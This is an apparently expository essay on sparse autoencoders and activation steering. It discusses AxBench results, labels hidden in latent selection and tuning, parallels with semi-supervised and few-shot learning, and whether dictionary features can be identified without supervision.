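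One likely reason is that the latents were chosen, using labels, for how well they detect a concept in text, which is a poor guide to how they affect what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found only a loose connection between how interpretable latents are and how well they steer a model. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, scored how well a language model could describe the latents of each, and compared these scores with AxBench steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell to about zero when they kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word.

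The linear probe had all 144 labelled texts and is the second-best detector in the table, yet it scores 0.098 on steering, below the autoencoder that had no labels. In the dog example, too, the probe's direction was the better detector and the worse steering vector.

Scores this low may not reflect any steering, because an unsteered model sometimes mentions the concept anyway. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports averages of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 for unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 AxBench concepts. The comparison is rough, since Wu and colleagues used different models and a different protocol, but it suggests that the plain autoencoder's 0.165 is about what an unsteered model scores, and that the probe may have made more answers worse than better.

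The methods with labels all had access to the same labelled texts, but their steering scores range from 0.098 for the probe to 0.741 for LoReFT. The probe learns to separate two groups of activations. ReFT-r1, LoRA and LoReFT learn to make the model produce responses like those in the training set, which is also what the steering test measures. This training requires labelled examples of the wanted output, but the probe's low score shows that having labels is not enough to steer well.

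ReFT-r1's steering lead over the autoencoder (0.543 to 0.165) is therefore much like the lead of a fine-tuned model over one that wasn't fine-tuned. This helps when choosing a tool, but it is little evidence of whether the autoencoder's latents are real features of the model. Similarly, prompting beat every other method in the original steering comparison without labelled examples, and nobody takes this as evidence that prompts explain how Gemma works.

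### Later results

Several groups have since beaten prompting on AxBench. The scores below are for layer 20, the layer most of these groups tested. "New concepts" are concepts that did not appear in the method's training data.

| Method | Labelled texts for the tested concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | Yes | 0.606 | 0.892 |
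| HyperSteer | Yes | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | Yes | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | Yes | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Prompting, new concepts | No | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | No, only for other concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS, new concepts | No, only for other concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 |

RePS, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and rewards the model for preferring the first when steered. It improved on ReFT-r1 but still scored below prompting on larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, a single RePS vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547.

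HyperSteer is a network that takes a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it. Stanford NLP lists it first for steering, with an average score of 0.917 against 0.894 for prompting, but the two averages cover different settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on the two settings where HyperSteer has scores, so HyperSteer's lead is small, and it does not lead on new concepts.

A-PSR, from Heyman and Vandeputte, is more interesting for the question of understanding. They found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes others, whereas ordinary steering vectors push every token equally. They therefore trained a vector for each layer, with a strength that depends on each token's activation, to reproduce the changes a successful prompt makes. Training uses 72 labelled responses per concept, so the AxBench score by itself is open to the same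 objection as ReFT-r1's.

But the method is also built on the claim that a prompt's effect at each layer lies along one direction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this separately from the steering scores. When a Llama model was prompted to be sycophantic, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than those from a differently worded prompt with the same purpose. For several kinds of formatting instruction, however, training hardly reduced the mismatch, and they concluded that one direction per layer is probably too few. Comparing activations can therefore provide evidence against the claim, whereas a high steering score cannot.

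FLAS has the best scores in the table. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) built it as a small network, inserted at layer 20, that uses the concept's description to shift each token's activation in three steps. It needs no labelled texts for a new concept, but it was trained on labelled texts for thousands of other concepts, and it outscored prompting on new concepts only when that training set grew to somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The network added to the smaller model also has nearly 98 million trainable parameters, so this is still largely a supervised-learning result.

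Other recent entries also train on each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) presents vectors that act only on the prompt's tokens. They beat prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.758 to 0.698) but not at layer 20 of the larger one (0.859 to 1.075). *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) compared a "shift adapter" with LoRA on the 500 concepts for the smaller model, training both separately for every concept. The adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. These tests used shorter answers and different instructions, so neither score belongs in the table above.

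The best autoencoder result without concept-specific training data comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*. They kept only latents with a high "output score", which measures how strongly a latent affects the model's output. This nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering scores on the larger model, to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1, which learns from labelled texts, scores 0.630 and 0.401 at those layers. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and name the latents, and got autoencoders close to LoRA's level but still below prompting. Both results suggest that the autoencoders' directions can steer better than the original comparison indicated, and that much depends on how the latents are chosen.

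## Labels that enter through choosing latents and tuning settings

Labels can raise a sparse autoencoder's score even if nobody used them to train it. To detect texts about dogs, someone has to decide which latent stands for dogs and how active it must be before a text counts as a match. To steer a model towards dogs, someone has to choose the steering strength. Labelled examples make all of these decisions easier. If researchers use such examples but still describe the method as unsupervised, or don't count them when comparing it with a probe, the result depends on hidden supervision.

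Papers usually report their tuning, sometimes in an appendix, but then compare the method with supervised ones as if it had used no labels. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues chose latents with AxBench's training labels, they listed the result as a separate method, so readers could see what the labels had added.

### Where labels can enter

Labels can inform every choice in this table, which follows the usual order of a study.

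| Choice | How labels can inform it | What this reveals about the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Training text for the dictionary | Collect text in which the concept is common | That the concept deserves latents of its own |
| Layer and dictionary | Try several and keep the best score | Where in the model the concept is easiest to read or change |
| Latent | Keep the one that best separates labelled texts | Which direction stands for the concept |
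| Threshold | Move it until the detector's answers match the labels | How active the latent is when the concept is present |
| Steering strength | Rate answers at several strengths and keep the best | How hard to push before the concept appears |
| Stopping point | End training when the validation score peaks | Which version of the method suits the concept |
| Judge | Ask a model that knows the concept's name to rate answers | What the judge counts as an instance of the concept |

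The training text matters because, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, an autoencoder reduces its loss more by learning common topics than rare ones. A researcher who trains an autoencoder on veterinary forums to study dogs has therefore used some knowledge of the concept, even without labelling any texts.

The amount of label information that enters depends on whether researchers make a choice once or separately for each concept. Choosing between two layers for a study of 500 concepts uses one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), which is far too little to pick out a direction for dogs. Choosing one of 16,384 latents for each of the 500 concepts uses up to 7,000 bits and determines the direction for each concept.

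When a language model judge rates whether dogs appear in a steered answer, the rating is a concept label for that answer. This is easy to overlook because the ratings look like measurements. It is harmless if researchers use the ratings only for the final score, but if they also use them to choose the steering strength, the method is learning from labels, including the judge's mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the answer a concept rating of 0. Tuning against that judge would favour strengths at which the model mentions Spain by name.

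### Choosing a latent is learning

Suppose we use labels to pick one latent from a dictionary of 16,384, the size of the smaller dictionaries in Gemma Scope. Since 16,384 is 2^14, this choice conveys at most 14 bits. Training had already fixed every latent's direction, so the labels contribute no other information to the direction.

Fourteen bits are enough to produce an impressive score by luck. Imagine that every latent is a coin flip, active on a random half of all texts whatever they are about. We have 144 labelled texts, half of them about dogs, and we keep the latent that agrees with the labels most often. A single latent agrees on 72 texts on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The best of 16,384 is usually about four standard deviations above the average, so it agrees on about 96 texts. In general, for $n$ balanced labels,

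$$\text{best accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{4}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where the 4 comes from the number of latents and grows very slowly with it. On new texts the chosen latent is still a coin flip. The table compares it with a linear probe of 2,304 weights, one for each number in an activation of Gemma-2-2B, fitted without any penalty to labels that are equally meaningless.

| Labelled texts | Best coin-flip latent, same texts | Fitted probe, same texts | Either one, new texts |
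|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.66 on the 144 texts used to choose the latent is therefore no evidence that it detects dogs. An accuracy of 0.9 would be evidence, because a latent would almost never score that high by chance. Even a perfect score on the probe's training texts is no evidence that the probe detects dogs.

This is also why choosing a latent may need fewer labels than fitting a probe. There are $2^{144}$ ways to label 144 texts. A dictionary of $2^{14}$ latents with fixed thresholds can reproduce at most $2^{14}$ of them, whereas the probe can reproduce practically all. Suppose one latent detects dogs perfectly and the others are coin flips. Each coin flip has a 1 in $2^{24}$ chance of matching 24 labels, so the expected number that match is $2^{14}/2^{24}$, or about 0.001, and 24 labels are enough to find the dog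 detector. The probe could fit the same 24 labels along infinitely many directions, most of which would do badly on new texts.

Real cases are less extreme on both sides. Many latents are inactive on almost all texts or respond to much the same things as other latents, so there are fewer chances for one to fit the labels by luck, though a free choice of threshold adds some. Penalizing the probe's weights rules out most of its bad directions, and taking a difference in means avoids searching through them. Choosing a latent also works only if the dictionary contains a suitable one. If it has none for dogs, more labels won't help, whereas a probe can keep improving. On AxBench, with 144 labels per concept, the probe detected concepts slightly better than the label-chosen latent did.

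Testing the chosen latent on new texts removes the effect of luck from its score, and the same test would reveal whether a latent from a dictionary of random directions had scored well by chance. But it does not make the method unsupervised. The latent still does well partly because it was chosen using labels, just as a probe does well on new texts because its weights were learned from labels.

### Latents chosen and named with forum tags

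Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 paper is a good example of declared supervision, since they call their own pipeline supervised. Their labels are the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, give their own posts. A post about baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb" (Major League Baseball).

The pipeline flags a post if a latent is active on more than a threshold share of its tokens. It tries 19 thresholds, from 5 to 95 per cent, and keeps the one whose flags best match a tag. It measures the match with a version of the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that have the tag with the share of tagged posts that the latent flags. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the score so that rare and common tags are comparable. The pipeline then drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that barely affect the model's output, and keeps the 50 best pairs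 of latent and tag. With dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, choosing a latent and a threshold for a given tag conveys up to 21 bits.

Tuning the steering strength requires more labels. Jørgensen and Hansen expected different latents to need different strengths, so they tuned the strength separately for each latent. For every latent, the model answered 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths, and the judge rated all 400 answers. To avoid rewarding strengths that did well by chance, they used cross-validation, which repeatedly picks the strength using some of the instructions and scores it on the rest.

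The autoencoders had this help when they achieved the result mentioned earlier, close to LoRA but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on Wu and colleagues' concepts, while the pipeline selects the tags that its latents match best. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, so easier concepts may explain part of the autoencoders' improvement.

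The result still tells us something about the model. The tags describe posts that the model reads, whereas steering changes what it writes, so the tags could have failed to predict the effects of steering. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the named concept appeared in the answers, the latents nearly matched prompting, and removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. The tags therefore often did predict what steering would do. In one answer steered with a latent tagged "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly.

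Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the pipeline's settings by hand on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums, inspecting the chosen latents and changing the settings to raise the judge's concept ratings. They kept layer 17 and four other forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) out of this process. The held-out forums test whether the recipe works on new topics, but not whether it works without labels, because each forum supplied its own tags. The recipe did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, where the latents steered poorly.

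### Selectors that use no concept labels

Labelled texts are not the only way to find latents that steer well. The output score that Arad and colleagues used on AxBench requires no text about the concept. It starts from the latent's direction and finds the 20 tokens that this direction promotes most when fed straight into the model's final step. The model then reads the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. If $p$ is the probability of the promoted token that now ranks highest among possible next tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

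$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{amplified}} - P_{\mathrm{normal}}$$

A latent whose promoted tokens were all forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess. Another latent responded strongly to "primary" in the input but had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Arad and colleagues found that latents in early layers mostly reflect the input, latents in late layers mostly promote particular outputs, and few do both. This helps explain why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering on AxBench.

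They then applied the output score to AxBench's latents for Gemma-2-9B, dropping those below a minimum score.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

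The near-tripling in the headline result compares the last row with the first. Within Arad and colleagues' run, the best filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total increase was present before any filtering. Their use of a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or of their own sample of instructions could account for that part of the increase.

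The filter also removes concepts from the average instead of finding better latents for them. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so if the latent for apple trees has a low output score, that concept is left out. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 in the same comparison include every concept. The filter does show that one can predict, without concept labels, which latents will steer well.

Little supervision remains in the rest of the procedure. Arad and colleagues chose each strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. Their criterion was how many of the latent's promoted tokens appeared in the answer, relative to how unnatural the text was as measured by a language model, so this step needed no concept labels either. The minimum output score is less clearly free of supervision, because anyone who picks the best value from this table is using the judge's ratings. At layer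 20, raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the steering score, but raising it to 0.1 gave by far the best result.

Wang and colleagues, in October 2025, proposed an even simpler selector based on the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, it compares the probability $p_{\max}$ of the likeliest next token with and without the latent amplified:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\mathrm{amplified}} + \log p_{\max}^{\mathrm{normal}}$$

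The change is −1.39 if amplification raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if amplification lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05. The selector ranks large changes highly in either direction, regardless of which token becomes more likely, so it contains no information about the concept. These are the average steering scores across 30 autoencoders for each model.

| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
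|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over the output score. The improvements calculated from the averages in their table are smaller, at 41, 37 and 13 per cent, perhaps because the reported figure averages over individual autoencoders.

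More supervision enters after the latents are ranked. For each autoencoder, Wang and colleagues formed several groups of highly ranked latents, some with only one to five members, measured how well each group steered and kept the best. Keeping the best group can produce a large gain even if the ranking is no better than random. Suppose one latent in ten has a steering score of 1.3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.13. If we draw three random groups of five, there is about a four in five chance that at least one group contains a good latent. That group then averages 0.26 or more, at least double the overall average. Wang and colleagues compared the two selectors at the same group size, which makes the comparison fairer, but some of the improvement over no selection may still be due to this kind of luck. They also used the judge's ratings to choose the steering strength from six values,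 which they tried on five instructions per concept.

### Rankings, combinations and strengths

Many steering methods combine a large number of latents instead of using one. They typically rank latents by how differently each responds to labelled positive and negative examples, and take the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou tested four such rankings in August 2026 (*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*). The tasks were to make text more positive, to make it less toxic, and to make a model answer from a supplied passage instead of from memory.

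Steering success levelled off or fell as the number of latents, $k$, rose from 100 to 1,500. Liu and colleagues also took the top 100 latents, replaced the lower-ranked half with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets beat the original. With 32 attempts, a few might do so by luck, so the best of them would need another test on new prompts.

They think this happens because an autoencoder often splits one concept among several similar latents, only some of which rank highly. They therefore added latents whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones. Over five repetitions with latents ranked by mean activation, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 59.7 to 62.7 per cent for sentiment and from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent for toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, it barely changed the success rate for toxicity (73.77 to 73.79 per cent). So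 the ranking misses some useful latents, but how much this matters depends on the model and the task.

All of these methods use labels to rank the latents, and Liu and colleagues also chose $k$ and the number of neighbours by performance. The difference in means of the raw activations has neither setting. On Llama-2-7B, it reached 45.0 per cent for sentiment, far below the best ranking's 65.6. When Gemma-2-2B had to answer from the supplied passage, the difference in means reached 60.3 per cent, slightly above all four rankings, with or without neighbours. The sentiment gap looks too large for tuning alone to explain, but tuning could easily account for a difference of a point or two.

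The strength is harder to set without labels, because researchers normally find it by trying many values. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dictionary could help predict the strength needed. They measured the smallest strength at which a latent made a model refuse at least 10 percentage points more requests. Latents whose directions had close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength was −0.55 on Gemma-2-9B, the clearest case, and no stronger than −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B.

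This could shorten the search but not replace it, because the geometry helps to rank latents by the strength they need but predicts almost nothing about the actual value. Khan and colleagues had also used knowledge of the concept before they used the geometry, since they had already narrowed the dictionary to latents that responded more to safety-related prompts than to neutral text.

### Two earlier fields with the same problem

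Because labels are expensive, semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena et al., 2018) found that researchers were tuning these methods with more labels than they trained them on. On SVHN, a standard set of digit images, many papers trained with 1,000 labels but kept about 7,000 for validation, although anyone who had those 7,000 labels in practice would train on them.

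Unequal tuning had also made the baselines look weak. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, an earlier paper had reported that adding unlabelled data cut the error rate from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent. When Oliver and colleagues gave that method and the labels-only baseline 1,000 tuning trials each, the error fell only from 20.26 to 16.37 per cent. The two papers used different models, so tuning may not explain the whole change. A larger, more heavily regularised network trained only on the labelled data reached 13.4 per cent, close to the 13.13 per cent of the best semi-supervised method on the standard network.

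They also calculated how many validation examples reliable tuning would require. If $n$ independent examples give a measured error $\bar{V}$ and the true error is $V$, then

$$P(|\bar{V} - V| < p) > 1 - 2e^{-2np^2}$$

With $p = 0.01$, we need about 18,400 examples to be 95 per cent sure that an estimate is within one percentage point of the true value. Many of the methods differed by about a point or less. The bound is cautious, and comparing methods on the same examples can require fewer. But when Oliver and colleagues did this with validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, they still couldn't tell the methods apart.

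Few-shot learning with language models ran into the same problem. The model is given a few solved examples in its prompt, and its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often used many additional labelled examples to choose that wording. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, using only five labelled examples to choose among up to 16 prompts for each kind. The chosen prompts achieved only 20 to 40 per cent of the accuracy gain that the best prompt had over an average one, so most of the benefit of a well-chosen prompt had depended on the extra labels. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

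Training settings had the same weakness. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks, averaged 77.3 when its developers chose its settings with validation labels. Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings, the stopping point and the share of words to mask, using only the 32 training examples. The average fell to between 73.0 and 73.4, below two older methods that scored 74.1 and 76.8. Choosing the two settings at random gave an average of 73.9. Perez and colleagues also noted that the developers of CLIP, an image model known for recognising classes without training examples, had tuned its prompts on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images.

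Few-shot researchers evidently repeated the mistake despite the 2018 warning. Work on sparse autoencoders has adopted parts of both lessons. AxBench sets aside instructions for choosing the steering strength, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept a layer and four forums out of their tuning. It is still uncommon to count tuning labels as part of a method's supervision, as Perez and colleagues recommended. The selectors above use no concept labels in their formulas, but their best results come from minimum scores or groups that perform best in steering tests.

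### Equal counting

Every method needs some tuning. A difference in means needs a layer and a strength, and a probe needs a penalty on its weights. If nobody could use labels to make these choices, comparisons would mostly test which method's default settings happened to suit the task. ADAPET's results show how much performance can depend on these choices.

This is a good reason to allow tuning, but the labels used for tuning should still be counted. Perez and colleagues proposed comparing a tuned few-shot method with ordinary supervised methods that have the same total number of training and validation examples. The same rule works for dictionaries. Suppose we choose a latent by its description and then pick its strength from 14 values, with a judge rating five answers at each. The method has used 70 labelled answers. A difference in means computed from 144 labelled texts and tuned in the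 same way has used 214 labelled items. If it wins, the extra 144 may be the reason. If we also use those 144 texts to choose the latent, both methods have used 214 items, and the result depends on how each one uses them.

Judged answers and labelled texts differ in how informative they are and how much effort they take to obtain, so a paper should report the number of each as well as the total. Giving each method the same number of attempts, as Oliver and colleagues did, also helps, although a method with more settings may gain more from them. Some information doesn't appear in any count. For example, a researcher who copies a layer or a minimum score from an earlier paper on the same benchmark benefits from the labels used in that work. Perez and colleagues advise choosing such settings again, using only the examples that the method is allowed.

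## Whether features can be identified with no labels at all

A dictionary is trained without labels, which are used only afterwards to pick out a latent or tune a steering strength. But unlabelled data generally can't determine the right feature directions on its own, because many different sets of features fit the same data equally well. A method arrives at one set only because of what it assumes. Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity, which seems to determine many of their features but not all.

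### The impossibility theorem

Researchers studied this question under the name of disentanglement before sparse autoencoders became popular. They assumed that a few separate factors generate the data, such as the type of car and the camera angle in pictures of toy cars. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one of its numbers.

Suppose each text has two factors, $z_1$ for how much it is about dogs and $z_2$ for how formal it is, both measured relative to the average. If they are independent and follow the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, their joint density is

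$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes by any angle leaves the distribution unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $u$ is high for formal texts about dogs, and $v$ is high for formal texts about other things. Both are again standard normal and independent of each other. With the directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for formality, a text's activation is

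$$x = z_1\,(1,\ 0) + z_2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) \approx u\,(1.13,\ 0.57) + v\,(-0.28,\ 0.57)$$

Both descriptions give the same value for every activation, and in each the activation is a sum of two independent normal factors. Unlabelled texts therefore give us no reason to prefer dogs and formality to $u$ and $v$, however many we collect.

A few labels are enough to identify the true factors. Suppose a method has returned $u$ and $v$, and we know that one text has the true factors (1, 0). Its recovered values are (0.71, −0.71), and the only rotation that takes these back to (1, 0) is one of 45 degrees. A reflection would also fit, but a second labelled text rules that out unless it lies on the same line through the origin as the first. Labels that record only whether a text is more about dogs than average also work, but more of them are needed. After $n$ such labels, the directions that could still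 represent dogs span $360/(n+1)$ degrees on average, which is 30 degrees after 11 labels and 10 degrees after 35.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to normal distributions. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways $f$ of rewriting the factors so that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ but every new factor depends on every old one:

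$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } z$$

A process that starts from $f(z)$ can therefore generate exactly the same data as one that starts from $z$. A method given only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so its answer is entangled in at least one case.

The theorem holds even for uniform factors. Two uniform factors fill a square, so a rotation alone would be noticeable because it would tilt the square. But we can transform each factor to be normal, rotate, and then transform the result back to fill the original square. This makes $f$ nonlinear. If we assume that the factors combine linearly and are not normal, this method no longer works, and independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals, can recover the factors. So the theorem still allows identification if the method makes assumptions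 that the data satisfy.

### Twelve thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into the methods of the time were good enough in practice. These methods were variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a few numbers, push those numbers towards a standard normal distribution, and rebuild the image from them. The team trained six methods on seven datasets, using six strengths of the added pressure to disentangle and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix a network's starting weights) for each combination. They knew the true factors of every image, so they could score all of the more than 12,000 models against those factors.

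The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a run with poor settings often beat a less lucky run with good settings. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models.

Reusing settings from a labelled dataset helped only a little. With a new random seed, the best settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7 per cent of the time if the dataset and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same. That fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed as well. A researcher with unlabelled images might have had an excellent model among 50 runs without being able to tell which one. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled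 Representations* (2020), extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

### Agreement between runs, or a hundred labels

One reply was to look for the good models by comparing runs with each other. Some variational autoencoders do disentangle, although in theory they shouldn't, because the normal distribution they are trained towards is symmetric under rotation. Earlier theoretical work traced this to details of their implementation, which tend to separate factors by how much each contributes to rebuilding the image. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) reasoned that successful runs should therefore arrive at the same axes, whereas failed runs can end up at any rotation.

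Their procedure trains a model many times with different random seeds and compares each run with others that have the same settings. If two runs have both found dogs and formality, each number in one correlates strongly with a single number in the other. If one run has found $u$ and $v$ instead, each number correlates with two numbers in the other run. The procedure gives higher scores to runs whose numbers match one-to-one, ignoring differences in order and sign. Across 5,400 models, this score selected models about as well as measures that require the true factors.

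This answers the selection problem, but only on the assumption that good runs agree more than bad ones. Duan and colleagues expect that of these autoencoders, but not necessarily of other methods. They could check this assumption only because two of their three datasets came with known factors. Agreement also doesn't make a set of axes the only correct one. Colour, for instance, divides equally well into hue and saturation or into red, green and blue.

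Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) instead allowed some supervision in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They trained groups of 36 models without labels and used 100 labelled images to choose the best of each group. Two of the three measures they tried ranked models on those 100 images much as the standard measures did on 10,000. Making a tenth of the labels random had only a slight effect on the choice, and rounding each factor to five levels did no obvious harm. Adding the labels to the training loss worked better than using them only to choose a model.

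A hundred labels can help this much because they are used only to choose from what unlabelled training has already produced, as when choosing a latent. But each of these labels gave the values of several factors, which is more information than a yes-or-no concept label gives.

### When sparse coding has a unique answer

Sparsity can break the symmetry because rotated factors are usually not sparse. Suppose only one of our two factors is active in each text. The activations then lie on two lines through the origin, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A text with the factors (1, 0) needs one direction from the true dictionary but two from the rotated one, where $u$ is 0.71 and $v$ is −0.71. If we allow only one active direction per text, the dictionary's directions must lie along those two lines, and we can change only the order and length of the directions.

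Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Let every activation be $x = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are $m$ directions and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are non-zero. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition:

$$Aa = Aa' \;\Rightarrow\; a = a' \quad \text{for all } a, a' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

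In other words, every sparse combination must produce a different activation. If this holds and the data cover the possible combinations well enough, any dictionary that rebuilds the data exactly with at most $k$ directions at a time must match the original, except for the order and scale of its directions.

One of their guarantees requires $k+1$ random samples from every possible set of $k$ directions. With 16,384 directions, that is about 400 million activations for $k = 2$ and more than $10^{170}$ for $k = 60$. Far fewer may be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that on the order of $n \log n$ samples suffice for randomly generated sparse codes in $n$ dimensions, though only when there are as many directions as dimensions.

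Real autoencoders don't meet these conditions exactly. They leave some reconstruction error, and no amount of data can separate features that always occur together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual encoder is probably too simple to compute the right sparse code, and that little is known about whether the learned dictionaries satisfy the conditions for uniqueness.

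Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified autoencoder without a sparsity penalty in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. It recovered the true features in general only if they were so sparse that two or more were almost never active at once. In one example, two features have opposite directions. At strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 they nearly cancel, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. This dictionary violates the spark condition for $k = 2$, because 0.2 of the first feature alone gives the same activation.

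### What different seeds find

If the data and the sparsity assumption determined the dictionary, two training runs with different seeds would learn the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

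Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One, whose description scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A good description therefore doesn't imply that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

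That conclusion is fair for a dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't apply equally to every latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of a given run reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, and most latents returned either nearly always or almost never. (They compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.) The rare returners contributed little to reconstruction and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. The type of autoencoder also mattered:

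| Type | Latents active at a time | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned thresholds | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| K largest kept | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison the most stable type also rebuilds the activations least well, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer it.

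The unstable latents look like a small version of the rotation problem. Individual latents changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents spanned the same plane across runs but lay along different axes within it. This explains how such instability can arise, but it doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

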